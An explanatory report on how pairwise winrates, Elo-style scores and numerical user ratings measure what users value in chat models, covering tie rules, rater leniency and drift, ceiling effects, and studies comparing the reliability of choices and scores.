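# Pairwise Winrates and Numerical User Ratings as Measures of What Users Value in Language Models

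## What do a winrate and a user rating measure?

Companies that build chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, rely on two main kinds of human judgment to learn which model serves users better. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A model's winrate is the share of comparisons it wins. A user rating is a number that a person gives to one answer or conversation on its own, and developers usually report the average.

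Suppose a tenant shows a chatbot a clause from her lease and asks whether she can move out early. Answer A is two dry sentences with the correct notice period. Answer B is longer and friendlier but omits the notice period. The developer can ask her which answer is better, or ask her to rate each one from 1 to 5. She might pick A if asked to compare them, and give A a 4 and B a 3 if asked to rate them.

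Some developers ask annotators for both a rating and a choice. According to *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a Cohere model, annotators scored each of two answers from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect) and then chose between them. Others ask only for the choice. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where anyone can send a request to two anonymous models and vote between their answers. The site doesn't ask for scores because it is hard to get so many different people to grade by the same standard.

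### Winrates and ties

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) defines a winrate as an expected value. An evaluator draws a request at random from a set, draws one answer from each model, and asks a person which answer is better. The score is 1 if the first model wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 for a tie. The winrate is the average score over the requests and over the answers the models might have produced. In practice it is also an average over the judges, since another person might have voted the other way.

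*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, has all three layers. It used 220 tasks, drew three answers per task from each model, and had three experts compare each answer with a human professional's work, for nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Most tests instead compare a model with another model, and the winrate depends heavily on which one. On general requests, Command A had a winrate of 68.8% against Llama 3.3 70B and 50.4% against GPT-4o.

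A winrate also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose ten people compare models A and B, and A gets four wins, three ties and three losses.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation for A | A's winrate | B's winrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | (4 + 1.5) / 10 | 55% | 45% |
| Dropped | 4 / 7 | 57% | 43% |
| Count as nothing | 4 / 10 | 40% | 30% |
| Count as a win | 7 / 10 | 70% | 60% |

Under the first two rules, a figure above 50% means that A won more often than it lost. Under the third, A gets 40%, which looks like a defeat even though A won more often than B. Under the fourth, both models score above 50%. The rule can also change a ranking. Another model with five wins and five losses against B gets 50% under every rule, so it ranks above A under the third rule, where ties count as nothing, and below A under the other three.

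Recent work uses all but the second of these rules to compute a standard winrate. Cohere counts ties as half. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) keeps ties in the total but counts them as wins for neither side. The main GDPval figure adds ties to wins, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which puts a dollar value on each task, credits a tie with the full amount. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) gives three figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking on GDPval, 70.9% for "wins or ties", 49.8% for "clear wins" and 61.0% for "no ties". The first two figures imply about 21% ties and 29% losses. Counting ties as half would then give a little over 60%, and dropping them would give 63%. OpenAI gives no formula for the 61.0%.

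The rule for counting ties sometimes makes little difference. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a test of models that imitate judges' questions to lawyers, computed winrates with ties counting as half a win and with ties counting for nothing, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But ties are often too common to ignore. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties made up roughly 30–40% of the votes in three large datasets from Chatbot Arena. The share of ties also depends on what people are asked. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), where people compared answers in seven languages, 13.8% of comparisons on overall quality were ties, against 72.4% on truthfulness and 94.6% on safety.

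A tie is also weak evidence that two models are equally good. Tang and colleagues had a language model grade the difficulty of 3,000 requests, and ties were about 37% more likely on the very easiest ones. The gap in strength between the two models was almost unrelated to how often people declared a tie. Both models succeed on an easy request, so the vote reflects how easy the request was. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, a half-credit formula recorded a tie when annotators picked opposite sides, even though none of them may have thought the two outputs were equal.

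### From votes to Elo-style scores

Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, and a table of that many winrates is hard to read and slow to fill. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, replaces it with one strength number per competitor. If A has strength β_A and B has strength β_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B))).

A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. Only the gaps between strengths matter, because adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change any prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard built from votes inside a chat application, fixes it by setting the model Llama 4 Maverick at 1000.

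Leaderboards usually stretch the strengths onto the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of β becomes 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, and the formula turns into

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the Elo-style scores. For a 100-point lead the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.562, and 1 / 1.562 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the time. The official table of FIDE (2021), the international chess federation, has the same .64 for leads of 99 to 106 points. The base of the exponent is part of the convention: with e in place of 10, the same 100 points would mean only 56%.

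The 64% counts a tie as half a win, as chess does. A model that wins 64 of 100 comparisons and loses 36 therefore gets the same score as one that wins 46, ties 36 and loses 18, even though the second model loses half as often.

Giving each model a single number also requires a strong assumption about how people vote. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, which implies that A beats C 76% of the time. Real votes may not follow this pattern, and the fitted strengths are then a compromise between inconsistent results. A gap in strength measures how often people prefer one model to another, but not necessarily how much they prefer it.

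### Rating formats and what an average assumes

Ratings come in several formats. Star ratings usually run from one to five. A Likert item is a statement such as "this answer was useful" with ordered replies from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which analysts code as 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. A slider lets the user choose any point in a range, such as 0 to 100. Thumbs up or down is a two-point scale, and its average is the share of thumbs up among the people who pressed either button. An end-of-conversation score covers everything the model wrote in a session, so a user who got nine good answers and one disastrous one has to rate all ten with a single number.

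A coarse scale hides small differences, including when developers use language models in place of people to compare or score answers. *IdeaReward* (2026) compared 21 automatic evaluators of research ideas. Those limited to whole numbers often gave equal scores to more than 40–60% of pairs, while evaluators with decimal scores produced far fewer ties.

Averaging ratings requires a stronger assumption, that the points on the scale are evenly spaced in value. Suppose a user rates model A's answers to two requests 3 and 3, and model B's answers 2 and 5. B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But suppose also that an answer rated 2 is close to useless to her and an answer rated 3 does most of what she asked, so that ratings of 1 to 5 are worth 0, 2, 8, 9 and 10 to her. A's answers are then worth 8 on average and B's are worth 6. The average rating favours the wrong model even though the user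 ranked all the answers correctly.

Ranking by average rating is reliable only if the rating is a linear function of value, that is, a × value + b with a positive a. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object to 1-to-5 scales because an answer rated 1 is not meaningfully five times worse than an answer rated 5. Averages don't need meaningful ratios or a true zero, but they do need each step on the scale to represent the same difference in value, which the labels 1 to 5 don't guarantee. Thumbs ratings avoid the problem of spacing between points, but they count a thumbs up for a corrected typo the same as a thumbs up for a correct diagnosis. People also use scales differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 3.

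### Order and size

The tenant's choice of A over B is ordinal information, which shows which answer she ranked higher but not by how much. Cardinal information also shows the size of the difference. Her ratings of 4 and 3 are cardinal to the extent that one step on her scale always stands for the same amount of value.

A winrate counts every loss equally, which can hide large differences in quality. In a follow-up, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade cases where GPT-5 had lost to the human professional. The most common grade was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could have used the work. Roughly 29% of the grades were "bad" or "catastrophic", with about 3% catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Another 23% of the grades rated the model's work better than the professional's.

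Some comparison forms record part of the strength of a preference. Cohere's annotators could call one answer "slightly better" or "much better", though these labels are only ordered, with no fixed distance between them. Cohere merged the strong and weak preferences before computing its winrates, after finding that keeping them separate did not change the ranking of models. This is mild evidence that strength of preference did not matter in its comparisons, though the result could differ in a test with a few very severe failures.

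Ratings also measure how good a user finds each answer, which a pairwise comparison doesn't. A comparison records a tie whether the user would give both answers a 5 or both a 1, and that difference matters to a developer. Scale AI lets its users choose between "both good" and "both bad", but its ranking formula counts either choice as 0.5, so the distinction is lost.

### Answers, kinds of task and whole models

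People can value an answer, a model's performance on a kind of task, or a model as a whole, and these are easy to confuse. The tenant judges an answer. A law firm choosing software cares about how well a model does a kind of task, such as reading contracts. A company picking one model for all its staff judges the model as a whole, including its price and speed as well as its answers.

Cohere's results show how the last two can differ. Against GPT-4o, Command A had a winrate of 50.4% on general requests, 51.4% on reasoning and 46.8% on code. The test set held about 350, 150 and 300 of these requests respectively, which puts the overall winrate near 49.2%. Without the code requests, it would be about 50.7%. This difference is well within the noise for 800 requests, but it shows that a model's overall winrate depends on the mix of requests chosen for the test set.

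Whitfill and Slocum instead take the preference between whole models as basic and derive preferences between answers from it. On their definition, a person prefers one answer to a request if, given two models that behave identically on everything else, they prefer the model that gives that answer. Each vote compares answers to a single request, so a collection of votes doesn't show how much the requests matter relative to one another. The choice between two models depends on this when each does better on some requests.

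### The average difference and the probability of winning

Write v_A(x) for the value of model A's answer to request x: how much the answer is worth to the user who asked, on a scale where differences can be added and averaged. If the model answers differently on each try, v_A(x) is the value of the answer it happened to give. Two quantities then compete for the title of "the better model":

- the average difference, which is the average of v_A(x) − v_B(x) over requests;
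- the probability of winning, which is the probability that v_A(x) exceeds v_B(x), plus half the probability that they are equal.

The gap between two models' average ratings estimates the average difference in value between their answers, and does so well if ratings rise linearly with value. A winrate that counts ties as half a win estimates the probability of winning, and does so well if people pick the answer that is worth more to them. Even with perfect judgments, the two measures can favour different models, because a winrate reflects only which answer is better, not by how much. The following example compares two possible versions of model A against the same answers from model B on three requests.

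| Request | v_B(x) | v_A(x), first version | v_A(x), second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Average value | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A's winrate against B | | 67% | 0% |

The first version of A beats B on two of the three requests but is worth less on average, because its one loss is larger than its two wins combined. The second version's answers have the same three values, distributed differently across the requests, and never beat B's. Both versions have an average difference from B of −1.

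The table also shows that a developer can calculate the average difference from the two models' averages, but not the probability of winning, which depends on which answers are compared with each other. A developer can therefore estimate the average difference by having two separate groups of users each rate one model, provided that the groups make similar requests.

The two targets cannot point in opposite directions if every win and every loss is the same size c. The average difference is then c × (2W − 1), where W is the probability of winning, so either figure can stand in for the other. The targets also cannot conflict if the differences are spread symmetrically around their average. The first version of A meets neither condition because it has frequent small wins and a rare large loss.

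## Why do people give inconsistent scores to answers?

Two people who think equally well of an answer may give it a 3 and a 5, and one person may give the same answer different scores on different days. A simple model separates the reasons:

score = leniency + stretch × value + drift + noise.

Leniency is the amount a rater adds to every score, which is negative for a strict rater. Stretch is the number of points the rater gives for each extra unit of value. A rater with little stretch gives nearly every answer a 3 or 4, while one with a lot of stretch uses the whole scale. Leniency and stretch together make up a rater's scale use. Drift is a change in the rater's standard over time, for instance as she gets tired or gets used to better answers. Noise is whatever else would change if she rated the same answer again. The rating form then rounds the total to a point on the scale and cuts it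 off at the ends, so on a five-star form 3.4 becomes 3 and 6.2 becomes 5.

Researchers can measure differences in how people use a rating scale by asking questions that have the same objective answer for everyone, so that any difference in the replies comes from scale use. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) introduces such questions for well-being surveys. It reports substantial differences in scale use among about 3,350 online workers, and these differences correlated with demographics. A developer could do something similar by having every rater score the same few answers.

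The model approximates the relation between value and score as a straight line. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) documents mild departures from a straight line in experiments and re-estimates more than 40,000 results from over 80 economics papers on well-being. Such departures rarely changed the direction of the effects, but they made the effects' relative sizes unreliable. If ratings of chat models behave the same way, a mild curve will seldom change which model has the higher average, but it can easily distort a claim that one update helped twice as much as another.

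### What cancels when one person judges both answers

Suppose a lenient and a strict user both read two answers, one worth 8 and the other worth 4.

| User | Score before rounding | Better answer (value 8) | Worse answer (value 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3 + 0.25 × value | 5 | 4 |
| Strict | −1 + 0.5 × value | 3 | 1 |

The two users agree about which answer is better, but the lenient user gave the worse answer a 4 and the strict user gave the better one a 3. If those had been the only two ratings collected, the worse answer would have scored higher.

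Subtracting one rater's two scores removes the problem:

score of A − score of B = stretch × (value of A − value of B) + difference in drift + difference in noise.

Leniency no longer affects the comparison. Stretch still affects the size of the gap, which is 1 point for the lenient user and 2 for the strict one, but it can't change which answer scores higher. Drift has no effect either if the rater judges both answers at the same moment. These benefits come from having the same person judge both answers, so a developer can also get them from ratings. A direct choice also avoids rounding, so a user can pick the better of two answers even if she would rate both 5.

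When different people rate the two models, leniency averages out only if people are assigned to models at random. Even then, it adds a lot of variance. Suppose leniency varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.8 points and noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. Ignoring rounding and differences in stretch, using separate groups requires about 2.8 times as many ratings for the same precision as having each person rate both models, because the variance per rating is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 instead of 0.36.

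When raters differ in leniency and aren't assigned at random, their differences can hide a real change in quality. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked throughout, and a second joined in May and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjustment for the reviewers it rose by 0.102 a month. Between early May and early August, the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, while the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.34. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

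Zhang and Esposito could make this adjustment because the two reviewers worked on the same batches. If the first reviewer had left the day the second arrived, nobody could have known whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent.

Psychometricians, who study measurement in tests and surveys, have long made such corrections to examiners' marks. A common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which predicts the odds that a rater gives a score of k instead of k − 1:

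log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k.

Severity is leniency with the sign reversed. The model can give each rater their own thresholds between scores, which allows for uneven steps and for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) fitted this model to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict, and one of the strict raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

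The correction changed the ranking of the language models, but scale use was not the only reason. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish first replaced raw averages with a statistical model that did not account for rater severity, a language model trained on human feedback overtook one trained on reference summaries. The ranking changed further when they added rater severity to the statistical model.

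### What a comparison leaves in

If two scores have independent noise, the difference between them is noisier than either score. When the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Assuming normally distributed noise and no rounding, the lenient user's 1-point gap in the example above would be reversed about 24% of the time, and the strict user's 2-point gap about 8% of the time. A direct choice between two answers is also noisy, and its noise may be smaller or larger.

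Differences in taste do not cancel out either. The model gives each answer a single value, but a user who wants a short reply and a user who wants a full explanation can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Neither user is mistaken, and correcting for leniency will not make their rankings agree.

Strictness is not always easy to distinguish from taste. In the job-interview study, the stricter reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than the other on delays but only 0.13 lower on the structure of the conversation. The stricter reviewer also flagged critical failures in fewer recordings, 2.0% against 5.0%. Zhang and Esposito found that the reviewers disagreed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video froze. A reviewer who dislikes short pauses marks down only the interviews that contain them, so this kind of strictness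 does not cancel out when two interviews are compared.

*Rating the Raters* (2026), which compares LLM judges with people as raters of hateful comments, reports that the two also differed in severity and that the difference depended on the question. The largest disagreements suggest that the models interpreted the most severe items more literally than people did but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

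### No shared reference point

To give a score, a rater needs some idea of what each number stands for, and rating forms often leave her to decide that herself. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) shows how inconsistent people's answers can be as a result. The study recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and each read ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company. There were 28 versions of the cases, which differed in the size of the company and sometimes in the harm to the customer. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was from 0 to 6, a second rated how much the company deserved punishment, also from 0 to 6, and a third decided how many dollars the company should pay as punishment.

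The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 responses at random for each of the 28 versions and taking the median as the jury's verdict. They repeated this with new juries. If juries are predictable, two sets of 28 verdicts should correlate strongly.

| What the jurors gave | Typical correlation, juries of 12 | Typical correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | .87 | .95 |
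| Punishment, 0 to 6 | .89 | .97 |
| Dollars | .42 | .80 |

People agreed about how badly the companies had behaved but not about how much money to award. In one version, the median award was $2 million, and 95% of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

Sunstein and colleagues call the cause "scaling without a modulus". A modulus is a reference item with a fixed number, such as a particular noise that counts as 5. Without one, people choose their own starting point but tend to keep the same proportions. One person may give a noise 200 and a louder one 500, while another gives them 10 and 25. In the measurement model, the second person's stretch is one-twentieth of the first's. Both people still put the noises in the same order, so the difference in stretch doesn't affect comparisons between scores from the same person.

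The dollar answers were so erratic that punishment ratings predicted the median award better. The researchers took the punishment ratings of 12 people, converted them to dollars with a formula, and compared the result with the median award of everyone who had judged the case. This was more accurate than using 12 dollar answers in 25 of the 28 versions, and the dollar juries' error was typically more than twice as large. The researchers fitted the formula to the same data, which somewhat overstates its accuracy, but the gap is large. Asking people to value answers in money could run into the same problem.

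The study is fairly good news for star ratings, because a scale from 1 to 5 is bounded at both ends and a dollar scale is not. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024), a later review of this research, reports that people come to agree once a scale has an upper bound and verbal descriptions at some of its points. Sunstein and colleagues also cite an experiment in which information about typical awards for similar injuries made the damages people set for pain and suffering much less variable. A rating form could reduce variation in the same way by showing an example of an answer that deserves a 3.

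Individuals' scores could still differ despite the high correlations on the 0–6 scales, because each verdict is the median of 12 people's scores, which evens out much of the difference in their leniency. Sunstein and colleagues note that individuals did vary considerably, and they found more agreement on the ranking of cases than on the absolute numbers.

### Scores depend on what came before

A rater without a fixed reference point may use whatever she has seen recently instead. Psychologists have studied this with a task called absolute identification, in which people hear one tone at a time from a set, such as eight tones of different loudness, and name its position in the set. They can tell two neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly when these are the only two in the experiment, but often confuse the same two tones in a larger set. Stewart, Brown and Chater's *Absolute Identification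 by Relative Judgment* lists limits of about 2.3 bits of information for the pitch of a tone and 1.7 bits for the saltiness of a solution, equivalent to identifying about five pitches or three levels of saltiness without error.

Scores also depend on the order in which people see the items. People rate each item as closer to the previous one than it really is, which is called assimilation. Items further back have a weaker, opposite effect, called contrast.

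To explain these results, Stewart and colleagues propose that people judge each tone by comparing it with the previous one, not with a stored scale. If the last tone was number 3 and the new one sounds two steps louder, they answer 5. Memories of earlier differences distort the estimate of the new one, which produces assimilation and contrast. In an experiment that supports this account, each of eight loudness levels was played at random as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous item had less influence on the answer, but accuracy fell. If people used a stored scale and the previous item merely distorted their judgment, accuracy should have risen.

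Other psychologists accept the order effects but dispute the explanation. Stewart and colleagues concede that some memory for absolute size probably exists, because in earlier experiments people's answers leaned towards the scale they had used the day before. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that people are more accurate after a large jump between items, which the theory could predict only by failing to predict other results. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the theory does predict the improvement when fitted to individual trials, but admitted that it underestimates how large the improvement is.

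Another dispute concerns sets with uneven gaps between the items, where people cannot label an item correctly from only the last answer and the size of the jump. Stewart and Matthews, in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, accept that people then need long-term knowledge of the spacing, but argue that this knowledge need not link sizes directly to labels. Critics regard it as the kind of long-term memory that the theory was meant to do without.

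Guest, Adelman and Kent tested the theory more directly in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* by asking people to make the comparison at its centre. They showed people lines of eight lengths and asked how many steps each differed from the one before. People did poorly, and their errors followed a different pattern from those in absolute identification. The patterns were much more alike when people instead matched a line against all eight lengths on the screen, which suggests that people in absolute identification compare each line with remembered examples. Guest and colleagues judge that the evidence leans slightly against purely relative judgment but that the question "remains contentious".

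This research only partly applies to ratings of chat models. The experiments use lines or tones that vary in a single respect, and participants usually learn the right answer after each trial. Chatbot answers vary in many respects, and users who rate them get no such feedback. Still, both sides accept that recent items affect judgments, and either theory gives a reason to expect an annotator's scores to drift over a long series of answers. The direction of the drift is hard to predict because a very good answer may raise the score of the next one through assimilation and lower the scores of later ones through contrast.

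Having nothing to compare with also affects scores. The mock jurors judged their first case alone, before they saw the other nine. Cases judged alone got scores closer to the middle of the scale. When jurors could compare cases, serious ones looked more serious and mild ones milder, though Sunstein and colleagues considered this effect much less important than the confusion over dollars. A chatbot user who rates a single answer also has nothing to compare it with.

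Many statistical corrections don't account for drift. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), commonly used versions of the Rasch model assume that a rater's severity and consistency don't depend on the order in which she rates. In the job-interview study, the gap between the two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, more than chance would easily explain. If both reviewers had become more lenient at the same time, Zhang and Esposito could not have distinguished this from an improvement in the agent.

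### Crowding at the top

Satisfied users often give the highest score available, so they can't give a higher one to an even better answer. The lenient user from the earlier example gives a 5 to both an answer worth 8 and one worth 10, while the strict user gives them a 3 and a 4. If a developer improves the answer from 8 to 10, the average of the two users' scores rises by 0.5 points instead of the 0.75 it would have risen without the upper limit. The better a model already is, the more of its further progress the upper limit hides.

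Trained raters crowd their scores at the top of the scale, as casual users do. In the job-interview study, at least half of the nine criteria got full marks in over 90% of recordings. In the OpenAI summary data, most raters rarely gave the lower scores and often gave a 7, especially for factual accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the summaries may have been that good, or the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart.

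Crowding also makes agreement hard to interpret. Two raters of the same summary gave exactly the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but two people who nearly always give a 7 will often agree by chance. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more was only .50 for factual accuracy and ranged from .31 to .48 for the other three criteria.

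### The Alexa Prize conversations

*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020), an early study of chatbot ratings, shows several of these problems together. It covers 3,608 conversations with Gunrock, the winner of the 2018 Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon's customers talked to experimental chatbots through its voice assistant. Each conversation was about films and lasted ten turns. Afterwards, the customer rated how likely they were to talk to the chatbot again on a scale from one to five.

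| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 10.7% | 11.2% | 15.7% | 18.4% | 44.0% |

Users gave the top score to conversations that an expert judged to be of quite different quality. The expert scored 50 of the conversations that users had rated 5, and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. Some of this was inevitable, because 5 was the maximum and the expert could only disagree by scoring lower. Liang and colleagues also cite Amazon's finding that users who gave several conversations the same score still had a clear order of preference among them.

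The researchers then had two experts compare about 400 pairs of conversations and choose which one would make them more likely to come back if they were the user, or answer "cannot tell". The experts agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.83. Their choices often contradicted the users' scores, though less often when the two scores in a pair were far apart.

| Gap between the two users' scores | Pairs where the experts preferred the lower-scored conversation |
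|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38.3% |
| 3 points | 22.0% |
| 4 points | 15.7% |

Random guessing would contradict the scores in 50% of pairs, so a one-point gap between two users' scores was almost useless for predicting which conversation the experts would prefer. The measurement model predicts this when the scores come from different people, because their leniency can easily differ by more than one point.

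The study changed the raters and what they judged as well as the format, so it doesn't establish that choices are far more reliable than scores. The users were untrained and scored a conversation they had just had themselves. The experts had experience with conversational systems, one of them from over a year on an Alexa Prize team, and they compared transcripts of other people's conversations. Two such experts may agree because they share professional standards, and they would probably have agreed better than the users on a five-point scale too. Their agreement also doesn't mean they are right about the users' experience. A user who gave a 5 to a clumsy conversation about her favourite film may have enjoyed it for reasons an expert couldn't see in the transcript.

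## How much more reliable are pairwise choices than scores?

### Paintings: the same experts in both formats

A cleaner test than the Alexa Prize study has the same people judge the same items both by scoring them and by choosing between pairs. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, with 15 specialists in Chinese painting and 150 paintings, producing a dataset called PPAINT. Five experts judged the 50 paintings in each of three categories (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures) on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

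Each expert scored every painting from 1 to 5 on each quality, which gave 3,750 scores. After a two-day break, the same experts saw the paintings in pairs and chose the better one or called a tie. They compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs on each quality, which gave 45,900 choices.

The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking of the 50 paintings and measured agreement with Kendall's W. For m raters who rank n items without ties,

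W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Each item's total is the sum of the ranks it received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if all raters give the same ranking and 0 if all the totals are equal. Five random rankings would give a W of about 0.2. The average W was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for scores, and it was higher for choices in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. These averages correspond to an average correlation between two experts' rankings of 0.74 for choices and 0.62 for scores.

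This comparison favours choices, because each expert scored a painting once per quality but saw it in about 24 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues therefore converted the scores into choices on the same 612 pairs, counting the higher-scored painting as the winner and equal scores as a tie. Experts still agreed more in their real choices, with a kappa of .373 against .306 for the converted scores. All five agreed on 42.4% of pairs with real choices and 28.7% with converted scores. Some of this gap probably reflects the coarse scale, since an expert who rates 50 paintings on a five-point scale must give many of them the same score.

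The researchers also varied the number of experts. A single expert's ranking correlated with the full panel's at .860 for choices and .791 for scores. The choices may have had a slight advantage because the experts made them second, after they had already studied every painting once.

Choices took about 108 hours of expert time and scores about 7, but the study probably collected more choices than it needed. Its five experts together made about 122 comparisons per painting on each quality. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets of pairwise comparisons and concluded that ten per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. Ten per painting on each quality would have taken the experts about 9 hours in total.

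The researchers still needed scores, because choices can rank the paintings within a category but can't show whether the best landscape is as good as the best figure painting, or whether either deserves a 4. To fix the scale, Zhao and colleagues used three to six reference paintings for each category and quality, whose scores the experts largely agreed on. They then used two statistical models to estimate every painting's value from the choices. On the 1–5 scale, the two models' estimates differed by 0.157 points on average with the reference paintings and by 0.282 without them.

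The advantage of pairwise choices could be smaller for chat answers than for these paintings. An expert can look back and forth between two paintings, but a user comparing two long answers has to read both and remember the first.

### Faces: a gain within individuals

In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019) tested best-worst scaling, a relative of pairwise comparison in which people see several items at once and pick the best and the worst. Participants saw five or six faces at a time, and a face's score was the number of times they picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst.

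In the first experiment, 389 people judged the attractiveness of 30 faces both in this way and on a scale from 1 to 9. Averaged over everyone, the two sets of scores had a correlation of .99. In two further experiments, on how distinctive and how trustworthy faces looked, separate groups used the two formats, and the averages had correlations of .86 and .98.

The formats differed more within individuals. People in these two experiments repeated the task after at least three days.

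| Judgment | Repeat correlation, best-worst | Repeat correlation, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | .66 | .53 |
| Trustworthiness | .76 | .63 |

Part of the gain comes from collecting more information. Picking the best and worst of five faces settles seven of the ten possible pairs, and each face appeared in five or six sets but got only one rating. A standard formula shows how much extra ratings would help. If errors are independent, averaging k ratings raises a reliability of r to

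kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Rating every face twice would therefore raise .53 to .69 and .63 to .77, slightly above the best-worst figures.

Averaging over more people also shrinks the difference in reliability. Burton and colleagues estimated how well the average judgments of one group would match those of another group of the same size. With 12 people per group, the estimates for distinctiveness were .81 for best-worst scaling and .75 for ratings. With 50 per group, they were .95 and .93. Using choices instead of ratings therefore adds little reliability when a developer averages over thousands of users, but it adds more when the developer wants to know what a particular user likes.

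### Translations: comparing while marking errors

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged the output of translation systems in three formats. The same three translators judged each text in all three formats. The table shows how much they agreed on which of two translations was better, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. As with kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

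| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One translation at a time, marking errors | .22 | .23 |
| Two side by side, marking errors | .25 | .36 |
| Two side by side, choosing the better | .24 | .24 |

Simply choosing the better translation raised agreement by .02 or less. The only large gain came from marking errors in two English-to-German translations side by side. Song and colleagues attribute this gain to translators marking shared errors more consistently. When both German translations contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 45% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 79% of the time if they saw them together. Choosing the better translation also took about 60% less time per translation than marking errors in one translation at a time.

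All the system pairs were close in quality by an automatic measure, which helps explain why agreement was low throughout. The study also had no simple 1-to-5 rating, so it compares choices with more careful scores than chatbot users give.

### Chat answers judged by people

The most direct test on chat answers found pairwise choices hardly more reliable than scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, took 720 requests, each with two answers, from a dataset published by Anthropic. A group of 33 computer science students rated answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers to a request or expressed no preference. Two students judged each pair.

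| Agreement on which answer is better | Direct choice | Inferred from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 59% | 54% |
| Opposite verdicts | 19% | 14% |
| Weighted kappa | .40 | .38 |

Pairwise choices produced more identical verdicts than scores did, but also more opposite ones, because scores led to more ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that preference data are better. With 720 pairs, a difference of .02 in kappa could easily be due to chance. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined, so some of the disagreement in both formats was about what counted as quality.

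The same student scored both answers in each pair, so the student's leniency cancelled out of the verdicts inferred from those scores. The result doesn't show that scores from different people would do as well.

### How often people agree on a choice

People often disagree when choosing between two texts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, cites earlier findings that people agreed with each other 81% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, and 66% of the time on Chatbot Arena. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56.0% agreement among people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Studies treat ties differently, so these percentages are only roughly comparable.

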